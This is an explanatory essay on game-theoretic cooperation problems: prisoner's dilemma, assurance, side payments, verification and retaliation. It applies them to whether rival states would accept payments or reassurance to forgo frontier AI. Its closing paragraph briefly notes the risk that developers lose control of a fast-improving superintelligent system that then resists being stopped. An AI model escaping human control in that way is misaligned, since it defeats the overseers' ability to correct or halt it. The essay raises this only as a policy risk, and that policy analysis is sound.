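# Side payments versus assurance: which remedy a cooperation problem needs, and what that means for inducements to forgo frontier AI

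## Two reasons states fail to cooperate, and what each remedy changes

In international relations, a cooperation problem arises when two or more states would all do better under a joint policy, such as a limit on weapons or pollution, but fail to keep to it. No world government can enforce a bargain between them, so each state judges for itself whether keeping its side is worthwhile. Other states can try to change that judgement with side payments, which offer the state something of value in return for cooperation, or with assurance, which gives it better grounds for believing that its partners will cooperate too.

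Which remedy will work depends on why cooperation fails, as scholars of international relations have argued. A government may break an agreement because it gains by cheating, or because it expects to be cheated. In the second case, it would gladly have kept its word to a partner it trusted. The difference matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at any given time, because a government that thinks such systems are dangerous may want to induce other governments to forgo them, and has to decide what to offer.

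Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives the distinction an exact form. Take two states, A and B. Each can restrain, which means keeping to an agreed limit, or race, which means pushing ahead as fast as it can. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. From the point of view of either state there are four possible outcomes, and so four payoffs:

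- R, when both states restrain
- T, when it races and its rival restrains
- P, when both states race
- S, when it restrains and its rival races

The letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and "sucker's payoff". A payoff is a number for how much a government values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, including security, money, prestige and the risk of disaster. The units are arbitrary, and the figures below are illustrations rather than estimates for any real state.

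### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Here T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is −1. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets −1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing.

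Slantchev (2005), in the university lecture *Public Goods and Institutions*, gives an example in which the United States and Canada each value clean Great Lakes at $2 billion, and cleaning up costs each of them $1 billion. If both clean up, each comes out $1 billion ahead. If only one does, the lakes are still clean enough for both, so the polluter gains $2 billion. The country that cleaned up also loses $2 billion in trade to its cheaper competitor, which leaves it $1 billion worse off. If neither acts, both get zero. Polluting is the dominant strategy for both countries, so the lakes stay dirty.

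The assurance game swaps the top two payoffs. R is now 4 and T is 3, while P is 2 and S is 0.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story that *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) traces to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who prefers stag may still go for the hare if he doubts that the other will go after the stag too.

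Neither state has a dominant strategy. If B restrains, A does better to restrain as well, getting 4 rather than 3. If B races, A does better to race, getting 2 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore the two equilibria in which neither state randomizes. Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome in the table, but racing guarantees A at least 2, while restraint could leave it with 0.

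The games differ in two gaps between payoffs. Temptation is T minus R, what a state gains by racing when its rival restrains. Exposure is P minus S, what a state loses by restraining when its rival races. In the prisoner's dilemma above, temptation is 1 and exposure is 3. In the assurance game, exposure is 2 but temptation is −1, because a state does worse by racing against a restraining rival than by restraining too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, wrote that the prisoner's dilemma contains "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect", while the assurance game contains only defensive ones.

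Other writers call temptation "greed" and exposure "fear". *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) sorts all such games by the signs of these two quantities, which adds two cases to the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. If temptation and exposure are both negative, restraint is best whatever the rival does, and neither state needs a remedy. If only temptation is positive, the game is chicken, in which each state wants to do the opposite of what its rival does. A payment of the wrong size can produce chicken, as discussed below.

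The tables show that both games can end with both states racing and getting 2 each. An outsider who sees two governments racing therefore cannot tell from that alone whether either wants to win or whether each is afraid of losing. The term "security dilemma" is also ambiguous. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use it for the assurance game, but note that some authors use it for games of the prisoner's dilemma type.

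### How confident a state has to be

In practice, A does not know whether B will restrain or race. Let p (unrelated to the payoff P) be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Let b be a payment, in the same units as the payoffs, that A receives if it restrains, whatever B does.

If A restrains, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p, plus the payment. If A races, it gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

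pR + (1 − p)S + b ≥ pT + (1 − p)P

Moving the terms with p to one side and those with 1 − p to the other gives the rule:

**p(R − T) + b ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)**

The left side is what A expects to gain from restraint if B restrains too, plus the payment. The right side is A's exposure, weighted by the chance that B races. Without the payment, this is the comparison that *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) made for companies deciding whether to invest in safety while their competitors might not. Askell and her coauthors used it to identify five factors that strengthen the case for cooperating. Four change the payoffs (a better R, a better S, a worse T, a worse P), and the fifth is greater trust, by which they mean a higher p.

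The lowest value of p that satisfies the rule is the required confidence. As long as exposure is larger than temptation, as it is in both tables, rearranging gives

required confidence = (P − S − b) / (R − T + P − S)

In the assurance game with no payment, the required confidence is 2/3, so A will exercise restraint if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that B will. A payment of 1 reduces the numerator from 2 to 1, which lowers the required confidence to 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma with no payment, the fraction is 3/2. No probability can be that high, so A would race even if it were certain of B's restraint.

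Here are the results for both games, counting a tie as restraint:

| Payment for restraint | Required confidence, assurance game | Required confidence, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | no level is enough |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 (certainty) |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, temptation is 1, so a payment of 1 for restraint removes the reason to cheat. A state that restrains alongside its rival now gets 3 + 1, the same as the 4 it would get by racing. But a state that restrains while its rival races gets −1 + 1, or 0, when racing would have brought it 2. Because it still stands to lose 2, it will restrain only if it is sure its rival will too. If the payment rises to 1.5, restraint brings 4.5 when the rival restrains and 0.5 when the rival races, compared with 4 and 2 for racing. These payoffs have the ordering of an assurance game, with a required confidence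 of 3/4. A payment slightly larger than the temptation therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, and the agreement may still collapse because each state fears that the other will race.

Once the payment matches the temptation, more money can make up for less confidence. Each further unit of payment lowers the required confidence by 1/2 in this prisoner's dilemma, until a payment of 3, equal to the whole exposure, makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. A payment below the temptation, such as 0.9, fails even with perfect confidence. A large enough payment therefore removes the need for assurance, but the first unit of payment is necessary however much assurance there is. Askell and colleagues make the related point that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold.

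The lesson depends on exposure being larger than temptation, which is not always the case. In Slantchev's Great Lakes example, both are $1 billion, so paying each country $1 billion covers both, and the payment needed does not depend on how much either country trusts the other. If temptation is larger than exposure, a medium-sized payment can make reassurance backfire. Suppose T is 6, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 1, so that temptation is 3 and exposure is 1. A payment of 2 removes the exposure but leaves some temptation, which produces the game of chicken. A state will then restrain only if it thinks its rival will probably race, so reassuring it about the rival makes it more inclined to race. Askell and colleagues attach the same warning to their advice on building trust.

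### Where the confidence comes from

The rule takes p as given, but a government has to estimate it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model it as a belief about what kind of state the rival is. In their version, a "normal" state has the preferences of the assurance game, while a "bad" state has those of the prisoner's dilemma and always races. A state cannot know which kind it faces, so its confidence in the rival's restraint can be no higher than the probability it assigns to the rival being normal.

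With the numbers in the assurance table, A will race if it thinks the chance that B is a bad rival is above one in three. If B is normal and knows how worried A is, B will expect A to race and so will race too, however much it trusts A's intentions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that once either state's mistrust is high enough, both states always race in the game's only equilibrium, even if both are normal and want the agreement.

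The same link can also help an agreement, because paying one state changes what the other believes. Suppose somebody pays A slightly more than 2 to restrain in the assurance game, and B knows it. A will then restrain whatever B does. B can be practically certain of this, which puts its confidence well above the 2/3 it needs, so it restrains without being paid. The same approach fails in the prisoner's dilemma. A payment of slightly more than 3 secures A's restraint, but B, now certain that A will restrain, races because it gets 4 from racing and only 3 from restraining. Only a payment or penalty directed at B will remove its temptation to race.

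Real decision-makers may not follow this rule closely. It depends only on temptation and exposure, so the size of the joint prize, R minus P, has no separate role. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 people. Each game was a single encounter in which defecting always earned more money, yet some people cooperated. The two main experiments varied temptation, exposure and the joint prize independently. The joint prize had the most reliable effect, with cooperation rising when mutual cooperation paid more relative to mutual defection. Higher temptation reduced cooperation among people who played several games with different payoffs, but had no significant effect among people who played only one. Exposure had no significant effect in either group.

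The participants were students and online workers, so the results are weak evidence about foreign ministries. Because every game was a prisoner's dilemma, they are no evidence about assurance games, where the whole problem is exposure to the other side's defection. They are still a reason to treat the required confidence as the level a calculating state should demand, and to expect actual governments to demand noticeably more or less.

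### What payments, penalties and inspections alter

A side payment is anything of value given to a state in return for its restraint, whether money, goods, access or a concession on another issue. Slantchev's example is the American promise to build two nuclear reactors for peaceful energy in North Korea in return for cooperation on non-proliferation. A side payment raises the payoffs to restraint. If the state receives it whatever its rival does, it raises R and S by the same amount, which reduces both temptation and exposure. A payment that stops if the rival races is weaker because it raises only R. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional payment of 2 lowers the required confidence to 1/2, while a payment of 2 that stops if the rival races lowers it only to 3/4.

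Enforcement penalizes a state for breaking an agreement, which lowers the payoffs from cheating. Suppose a state that races against a restraining rival receives a penalty of 2. T drops from 4 to 2 and the temptation is gone, but the victim is no better off, so exposure is still 3 and the required confidence is 3/4. The payment that lapses gives the same figure, because raising R by 2 and lowering T by 2 change the gap between them by the same amount. If the penalty falls on every state that races, even when its rival also races, then P drops too and the required confidence is 1/2.

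*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016), a simulation study of cooperation among firms, argues that the temptation to exploit others and exposure to exploitation are distinct practical problems with "distinct families of solutions". Punishing offenders reduces what a firm can gain by exploiting others. Compensating victims reduces the harm of being exploited. Restitution, which makes the offender compensate the victim, does both. If a cheating state had to pay its victim 2 in the prisoner's dilemma above, T would fall to 2, S would rise to 1, and the required confidence would be 1/2. That is as good a result as an unconditional payment of 2 achieves, without needing an outside party to fund it. Courts can order firms to pay restitution, but between states someone has to make the cheat pay, and Slantchev points out that international punishment usually hurts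 the punisher too. Economic sanctions reduce the sender's own trade, which is one reason governments often apply them badly and potential cheats may not believe the threat.

Assurance is whatever raises p, a state's confidence that its rival is showing restraint and will continue to. It does not change the four payoffs. Its most familiar source is verification, the inspection and monitoring that show whether a state is complying. In the assurance game, inspections that raise p from 1/2 to 3/4 change a state's choice from racing to restraint, but even perfect inspections would not change its choice in the prisoner's dilemma without side payments.

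Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish "misperception", the imperfect observation of a rival's actions, from "mistrust", uncertainty about its preferences or capabilities. A clean inspection report addresses misperception directly but mistrust only indirectly, because inspectors see what a state does, and a state that would like to cheat may be waiting to do so. Monitoring can also reduce confidence. In Slantchev's account of the lakes, the United States measures more pollution than it expected and accuses Canada of cheating. Canada replies with its own studies showing that pollution is down on its shore, and accuses the United States in turn. Each government then has to decide whether to retaliate on evidence that the other disputes.

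Verification also helps when an agreement runs over time, because a state that detects cheating can go back to racing. This kind of retaliation is the most common form of enforcement between states, and it doesn't require a court. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma without payment is played over a four-year agreement, with payoffs averaged by year. If the victim discovers the cheating after one year and then races, the cheater gets 4 for one year and 2 for each of the other three, an average of 2.5. It would have averaged 3 by keeping the agreement. The victim averages 1.25 instead of −1. Temptation falls to −0.5 and exposure to 0.75, so the game becomes an assurance game with a required confidence of 0.6. Askell and colleagues also note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have a payoff structure closer to a stag hunt.

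The speed of detection matters in this example. If the victim needs two years to detect the cheating, the cheat averages exactly 3, and restraint again requires certainty. If detection takes three years, the cheat averages 3.5, and cheating is tempting again. These figures also assume that a year's head start gives only a year's advantage. If cheating produces a lasting lead, the victim's return to racing removes less of the cheat's gain, and even prompt detection may leave cheating tempting.

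## The argument that the remedy should fit the problem

Sen (1967) first compared the two games in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper about how much a society should save for the future. In Sen's isolation paradox, each person does better by not saving, whatever the others do, although everyone would prefer universal saving to no saving at all. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In his assurance problem, each person prefers to save if everyone else does, and not to save otherwise.

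A guarantee that everyone else will save therefore solves the assurance problem but not the isolation paradox. In *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Hammond (2008) adds that anyone who cares about total welfare should want to turn the isolation paradox into an assurance problem, since only the assurance problem has a good outcome that people will stick to.

Restraint is also harder to sustain in Sen's version than in the two-state game, because a single defector spoils the result for everyone. Suppose ten states play the assurance game with the payoffs in the first assurance table above, and each believes that any one of the others has a 95% chance of showing restraint, independently of the rest. With one partner, 95% is far above the 2/3 confidence a state needs. With nine partners, the chance that all of them show restraint is about 63%, which is below 2/3, so the state races.

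### Jervis on making restraint safer

Jervis took the assurance problem from Rousseau's stag hunt and asked why any hunter would chase a rabbit when they all prefer the stag. A hunter may not understand the situation, may fail to control himself when a rabbit runs past, or may doubt some third member of the group. Voicing that doubt makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to doubt him.

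States also face problems that the hunters do not. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors, so its partners must worry about later governments too. A state may also want to control land or resources abroad purely to protect what it has. And many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could raid the coasts and cut the trade of any other maritime power, whatever Britain intended.

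Jervis proposes the same five remedies for both games. Four act on the payoffs and one acts on confidence, and Askell and her coauthors later applied all five to AI companies. Jervis gives most weight to S, the payoff from restraining alone, because he thinks the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does.

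That reasoning led some American defence analysts, around 1960, to argue that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less cause to panic. Jervis grants that the United States would lose some ability to coerce, and that the Soviet Union might use its new safety as a shield for hostile acts.

Jervis's oddest example is a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He argued that the guarantee would make them more likely to stay. Each person was willing to stay if most others did, but in a mass exodus the last to leave would get the worst price, so each had reason to go early. Jervis calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but the preferences he describes are those of an assurance game, and the guarantee works by removing the fear of being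 last.

The same device works in the numerical assurance game. A guarantee could pay a state 2 if it restrains and its rival races, and nothing otherwise. S then rises from 0 to 2, the same as P, so the state loses nothing by restraining even if its rival races, and its required confidence drops to zero. Paying the state 2 for restraint whatever its rival does has the same effect, but that payment is due every time the state restrains, while the guarantee pays nothing if both states restrain. Money can therefore address fear as well as greed, depending on which gap between payoffs it closes.

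### Sorting problems by their game

By the 1980s the prisoner's dilemma had become the standard model of international cooperation, and several scholars thought it had led people to neglect other models. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, called it a mistake to treat that game as the only problem of collective action. Stein had already distinguished two kinds of problem in a 1982 article, which he revised as a chapter of *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990). In a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, states that choose separately reach an outcome they both dislike, so they need to collaborate. In a dilemma of common aversions, they want to avoid the same outcome but disagree about what to do instead, so they need to coordinate.

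Choosing a shared technical standard is a coordination problem. Two governments both lose if their telephone systems cannot connect, but each wants the other to adopt its design. Once they settle on one, neither gains by leaving it, so the agreement needs no outside enforcement. Aggarwal and Dupont's textbook chapter, *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, gives the example of Britain and the United States during the Second World War. Both agreed that the postwar economy needed a common monetary order, but they fought over whose plan it would follow, and inspectors could not have helped settle that dispute.

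Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, warns that some conflicts belong to none of these games. In what he calls deadlock, at least one state prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, so P is greater than R. If both superpowers would rather race than accept arms control, he writes, conflict is inevitable, and it makes no sense to ask why they failed to cooperate. He advises analysts who see conflict to consider first that the states may have no common interest.

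In Deadlock, the usual form of enforcement, threatening to resume racing, also fails, because it does not deter a state that prefers racing to mutual restraint. A party that wanted the state's restraint enough could still pay for it, but the payment would have to cover what the state gives up by joining the agreement as well as what it could gain by cheating.

Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, sorted cooperation problems into four types and asked what kind of institution suits each. Three of the types are collaboration (the prisoner's dilemma), coordination and assurance. In the fourth, which she calls suasion, one state will cooperate whatever the other does, and the other knows it.

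Her example is the Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The United States wanted controls even if it had to apply them alone. The European allies could sell to the East and rely on American controls to protect the balance of power. In their version, Aggarwal and Dupont rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first.

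| Suasion game | Europe restricts sales | Europe sells |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restricts sales** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **United States sells** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Europe does, the United States does better by restricting sales. Europe expects this, so it sells. The result is Europe's favourite outcome and America's second best.

Assurance would not help here, because the Europeans already trust the United States to keep its controls, and that confidence is why they keep selling. The United States also cannot easily threaten to drop its controls. The Europeans would restrict sales if they believed the threat, since they rank 2 above 1, but carrying it out would leave the United States worse off than tolerating European sales. The United States therefore has to bring in something from outside the game, such as a reward or penalty on another issue, which scholars call issue linkage.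 For example, if full European participation were worth $10 billion to the United States and the lost sales cost Europe $4 billion, any payment between those amounts would leave both better off.

Martin sees the same imbalance in NATO, where the United States contributed a disproportionately large share of the alliance's resources. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, mentions a case in which the willing party did make a side payment. The United States "bought" Japan's entry into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, by giving trade concessions to several European states.

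### What these scholars prescribe for the prisoner's dilemma

A common summary of this literature is that prisoner's dilemmas call for side payments and assurance games call for reassurance. This is fair enough for assurance games, but it is less precise than the sources about prisoner's dilemmas.

| Text | Game | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sen | Isolation paradox | Enforcement, since confidence in others is not enough |
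| Sen | Assurance problem | Assurance that everyone else will cooperate |
| Jervis | Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma | Protection against exploitation, inspection, smaller steps, extra benefits for the other side |
| Stein | Dilemma of common interests | Collaboration under joint rules |
| Stein | Dilemma of common aversions | Coordination, which enforces itself |
| Snidal | Prisoner's dilemma and coordination | Separate treatment of the two |
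| Oye | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken | Changed payoffs, repeated dealings with detection and reciprocity, fewer players |
| Martin | Collaboration | Credible retaliation in a lasting relationship |
| Martin | Coordination | Multilateral rules and bargaining |
| Martin | Suasion | Issue linkage, by threat or reward |
| Martin | Assurance | Information about what partners want |

The usual remedy for a symmetric prisoner's dilemma is to repeat the game, make cheating visible and respond in kind. Martin cites the result that cooperation can last in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if states value the future highly enough and can credibly threaten to retaliate. Oye says much the same, and stresses that a state must be able to tell cooperation from cheating before it can respond to either.

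The arithmetic is simple. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1, repeated every year with no fixed end, and suppose a state answers any cheating by racing from then on. Cheating gains the cheat 1 this year (4 rather than 3) and costs it 1 in every later year (2 rather than 3). Let δ be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year. The later losses then add up to δ/(1 − δ), and restraint is at least as good as cheating when

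**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

The threshold discount factor here is 1/2, so a government that cares at least half as much about next year as about this one will keep the agreement without being paid. Adding a yearly payment of 0.5 for restraint to the threat of retaliation lowers the threshold to 1/4, so payment helps with governments too impatient for retaliation alone to deter.

Payments also fit this game badly because two equal rivals have only each other to pay them. Suppose each promises the other 2 for restraining. If both restrain, the payments cancel and each still gets 3. If one races, it owes 2 and receives nothing, so it ends up with 2 and the other with 1, the same payoffs that restitution produced earlier. The scheme works only if a state that has just broken its promise to restrain still keeps its promise to pay.

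Still, the literature does not rule out payments. Jervis says that a state can help itself by increasing the other side's gains from mutual cooperation, even if the other side gets the entire increase, as long as the benefit does not make the recipient strong enough to be a greater threat later. Aggarwal and Dupont list rewards as well as punishments under enforcement, and cite the International Monetary Fund's lending to countries that follow its advice.

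An accurate version of the argument is therefore roughly that when similar states are each tempted to cheat, the remedy is to make cheating easy to detect and to penalize it. Where one state wants the agreement much more than the other, it may have to pay or pressure the reluctant one. Where both want the agreement but neither trusts the other, the remedy is to make restraint safer and give each side more reason to trust the other. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting problems this way, arguing that states have to bargain over terms and then enforce them whatever the issue.

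### What the wrong remedy costs

Paying a state that only wants assurance can be a waste. In the assurance game, a state that is 90% confident its rival will restrain itself expects 3.6 from restraint and 2.9 from racing. It would restrain without payment, so paying it changes nothing. At 50% confidence, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so a payment of 0.5 is enough to change its choice. But the state still fears that its rival will race, and the payer has to keep paying for as long as that fear lasts. Inspections that raised its confidence to 2/3 would have had the same effect as the payment.

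Haggling over the payment can also damage trust. Suppose again that states are either normal or bad, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky, and that A thinks there is a 3/4 chance that B is normal. That is enough for A to show restraint if it expects normal states to do the same. If B then asks for money, and bad states always ask while normal states ask half the time, A's estimate falls to 0.6, below the 2/3 it needs. The request therefore makes A more likely to race, unless the payment is large enough to hold even a bad state to the agreement.

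A normal state may still be tempted to ask for payment. Jervis warns that if one side seems to have little choice but to cooperate, the other can threaten to walk away unless it gets more, and he cites de Gaulle's successful threats to break up the European Common Market. Lipson calls this blackmail, meaning that a state threatens to do something it does not want to do for its own sake unless it is compensated. A government known to pay for restraint should expect such threats.

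Reassuring a state that wants to cheat is more dangerous. In the prisoner's dilemma, better evidence of A's good faith only makes it safer for B to race, which leaves A with −1.

Jervis's example is British policy towards Hitler. British leaders were inclined to believe, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War, that Germany had limited and legitimate grievances and that a fairer international order would satisfy it. Jervis considers the policy well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, but Hitler's Germany did not accept it, and the policy "helped destroy Europe".

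However, the case is not a clean test of reassurance, because Britain also made concessions that amounted to side payments, most famously when it agreed at Munich in 1938 to the transfer of Czechoslovak territory to Germany. These concessions strengthened Germany, which violated Jervis's condition. It is also doubtful that Hitler had the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. If he preferred expansion by war to any settlement Britain could accept, the game was deadlock, and a better mixture of payment and reassurance would not have prevented war.

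The opposite mistake is to threaten a state that is merely afraid. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that the North Atlantic Treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any country that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. Jervis quotes the exchange as a failure of empathy. By Acheson's reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved Soviet guilt. A government that reasons this way will read every sign of fear as greed and respond with measures that make the other side more afraid.

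Since a government often cannot tell which kind of state it faces, Jervis recommends limiting the damage from a wrong guess by breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones. If the prisoner's dilemma is divided into ten equal stages, a state that cheats at the first stage gains 0.1 and, if the other side then races, loses 0.1 at each of the nine remaining stages. The victim's exposure at any one stage is 0.3 instead of 3. At the last stage, however, a cheat has no later cooperation to lose, and a state that expects cheating then has less reason to cooperate earlier. Small steps are also poor evidence of intentions, because a state planning to cheat later gives up little by behaving well while the stakes are low. Kydd's theory of reassurance starts from that difficulty and examines how large a sacrifice a gesture must involve before only a trustworthy state would make it.

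## Whether rival AI programmes need payment or reassurance

Writers on AI policy disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. Some hold that each government gains by racing no matter what the other does, so an agreement would depend on payment or enforcement. Others hold that the technology is too dangerous for any informed government to want to build it, even if its rival held back, and that the main obstacle to an agreement is mistrust. Most of these writers are discussing either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability.

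### The case that racing pays whatever the rival does

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument for the first view in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, which would make any arms control treaty extremely unstable. He thought "breakout" would be too easy. A government that abandoned the treaty could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, and a rival only months behind might never catch up.

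Aschenbrenner also argued against expecting governments to cooperate once they understand the danger. He wrote that a government that takes the technology seriously enough to fear it will also realize that economic and military predominance is at stake.

His argument rests on two motives, the incentive to race ahead (temptation) and the fear that others will act on that incentive (exposure). Fear alone would make the treaty an assurance problem. The claim that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does holds only if a government would want superintelligence even when it is sure that nobody else is building it.

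Hunter Ash, a commentator, argued in 2026 that deterrence works differently for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and each side's ability to retaliate deters the other. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics believe, Ash wrote, building it and "firing" it are the same act. A state that kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with if a rival switched on a system built in secret. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes this argument to rebut it.

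Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, model the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a cautious pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B, a smaller payoff from adopting the technology later. (A and B are now payoffs, not states.) If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than 1/2. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of misuse, war or loss of control.

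These are the expected payoffs for one country:

| RAND model | Rival stays cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country stays cautious** | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

Subtracting the top left entry from the bottom left gives the temptation, (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first part is the reward for speed: how much accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

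**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

and an assurance game, which Abraham and her coauthors call a coordination game, when c is larger. Subtracting the top right entry from the bottom right gives the exposure, which is the reward for speed alone. The risk cancels out because a country whose rival is already accelerating bears c whatever it does.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 1/4. The reward for speed is then 1/4 of 80, or 20. If c is 10, a country gets 60 when both are cautious and 70 when it alone accelerates, so it accelerates. If c is 25, accelerating alone brings only 55, so a country does better to stay cautious if the other does. The exposure is still 20, however. The required confidence in this model is always the reward for speed divided by c, which here is 20/25, or 80%.

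According to the RAND report, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma if both governments judged that the benefits of being first outweighed the risks. Despite its title, the report does not conclude that the race must be one.

The cautious option in this model still ends in AGI, so a proposal to forgo AGI changes the payoffs. Suppose that A and B agree not to build it at all, and that they measure gains over a world without it. Mutual restraint is then worth 0 rather than 60. A country that breaks the agreement is sure to be first and gets 100 − c, so c has to exceed 100, rather than 20, to remove the temptation to break it. If c is between 60 and 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is below 60, the game is deadlock, because both countries would rather race than have no AGI. A government that could accept a slowdown without payment might therefore still need a large payment to accept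 a ban.

### Why retaliation is weaker when AGI ends the game

The usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma between equals is the threat to answer cheating with cheating, which can be carried out only if the players meet again. Abraham and colleagues therefore extended their model over many rounds. In each round, AGI arrives and ends the game with a fixed probability h. Otherwise, both countries collect an interim return on their ordinary progress in AI and choose again.

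They first suppose that each country picks one pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives. Caution is then stable if

[h / (1 − h)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where C is the interim return when both are cautious and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With a temptation of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, caution has to earn about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50% chance it has to earn 10 more. Yet accelerating would normally earn more, not less, in the short run. One exception, which the authors mention among the limits of their model, is that haste might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls development.

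Retaliation does better because a country that cheats gains an advantage for only one round and then faces the dangers of an open race. Suppose both countries start cautiously, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from the next round on. If the interim returns are the same in every case, the condition for cooperation that Abraham and her coauthors derive reduces to c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example with a reward for speed of 20 and a c of 10, both countries stay cautious as long as h is below 1/2, even though the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma.

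In an ordinary repeated game, the victim of cheating can always respond in a later round, but here the cheat may reach AGI first. A government's patience does not help if there is no later round in which to punish its rival. As h, the probability that the cheat reaches AGI before the victim can respond, approaches 1, the game becomes the one-round version.

A "round" is the time it takes to discover cheating and respond. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given month. If the victim discovers the cheating within a month, the chance that AGI arrives during the round (h) is 5%, and the threat is more than enough to deter cheating. With a 14-month delay, h rises to about 51% and the threat fails.

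Even this may be too favourable to retaliation. In the model, a round of cheating that does not produce AGI leaves no lasting lead, and the chance of AGI never rises. An intelligence explosion would violate both assumptions, since each advance the cheat made would speed up the next. The RAND paper acknowledges that the probability might grow as research accumulates. In Aschenbrenner's breakout scenario, it grows quickly and mainly for the side that cheated.

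### The case that the danger removes the temptation

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage but, unlike him, argue that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. They call this the Manhattan trap, after the American project to build the atomic bomb. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes three dangers that a racing state would have to survive one after another.

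The first is war. If Chinese planners thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they would have to choose between accepting subordination and attacking, perhaps with limited strikes or cyberattacks on data centres and chip factories. Secrecy probably would not prevent this, because rivals can watch energy use and researchers' movements. China would keep pace if it could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if it could not, so the racing state is badly placed either way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

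A system that could overpower every rival military, including those with advanced AI, would probably have to improve very fast, which raises the risk of losing control of it. Its developers would have little time to develop new methods of control, and existing methods might no longer work. If they lost control, the same capabilities that made winning attractive would make the system harder to stop.

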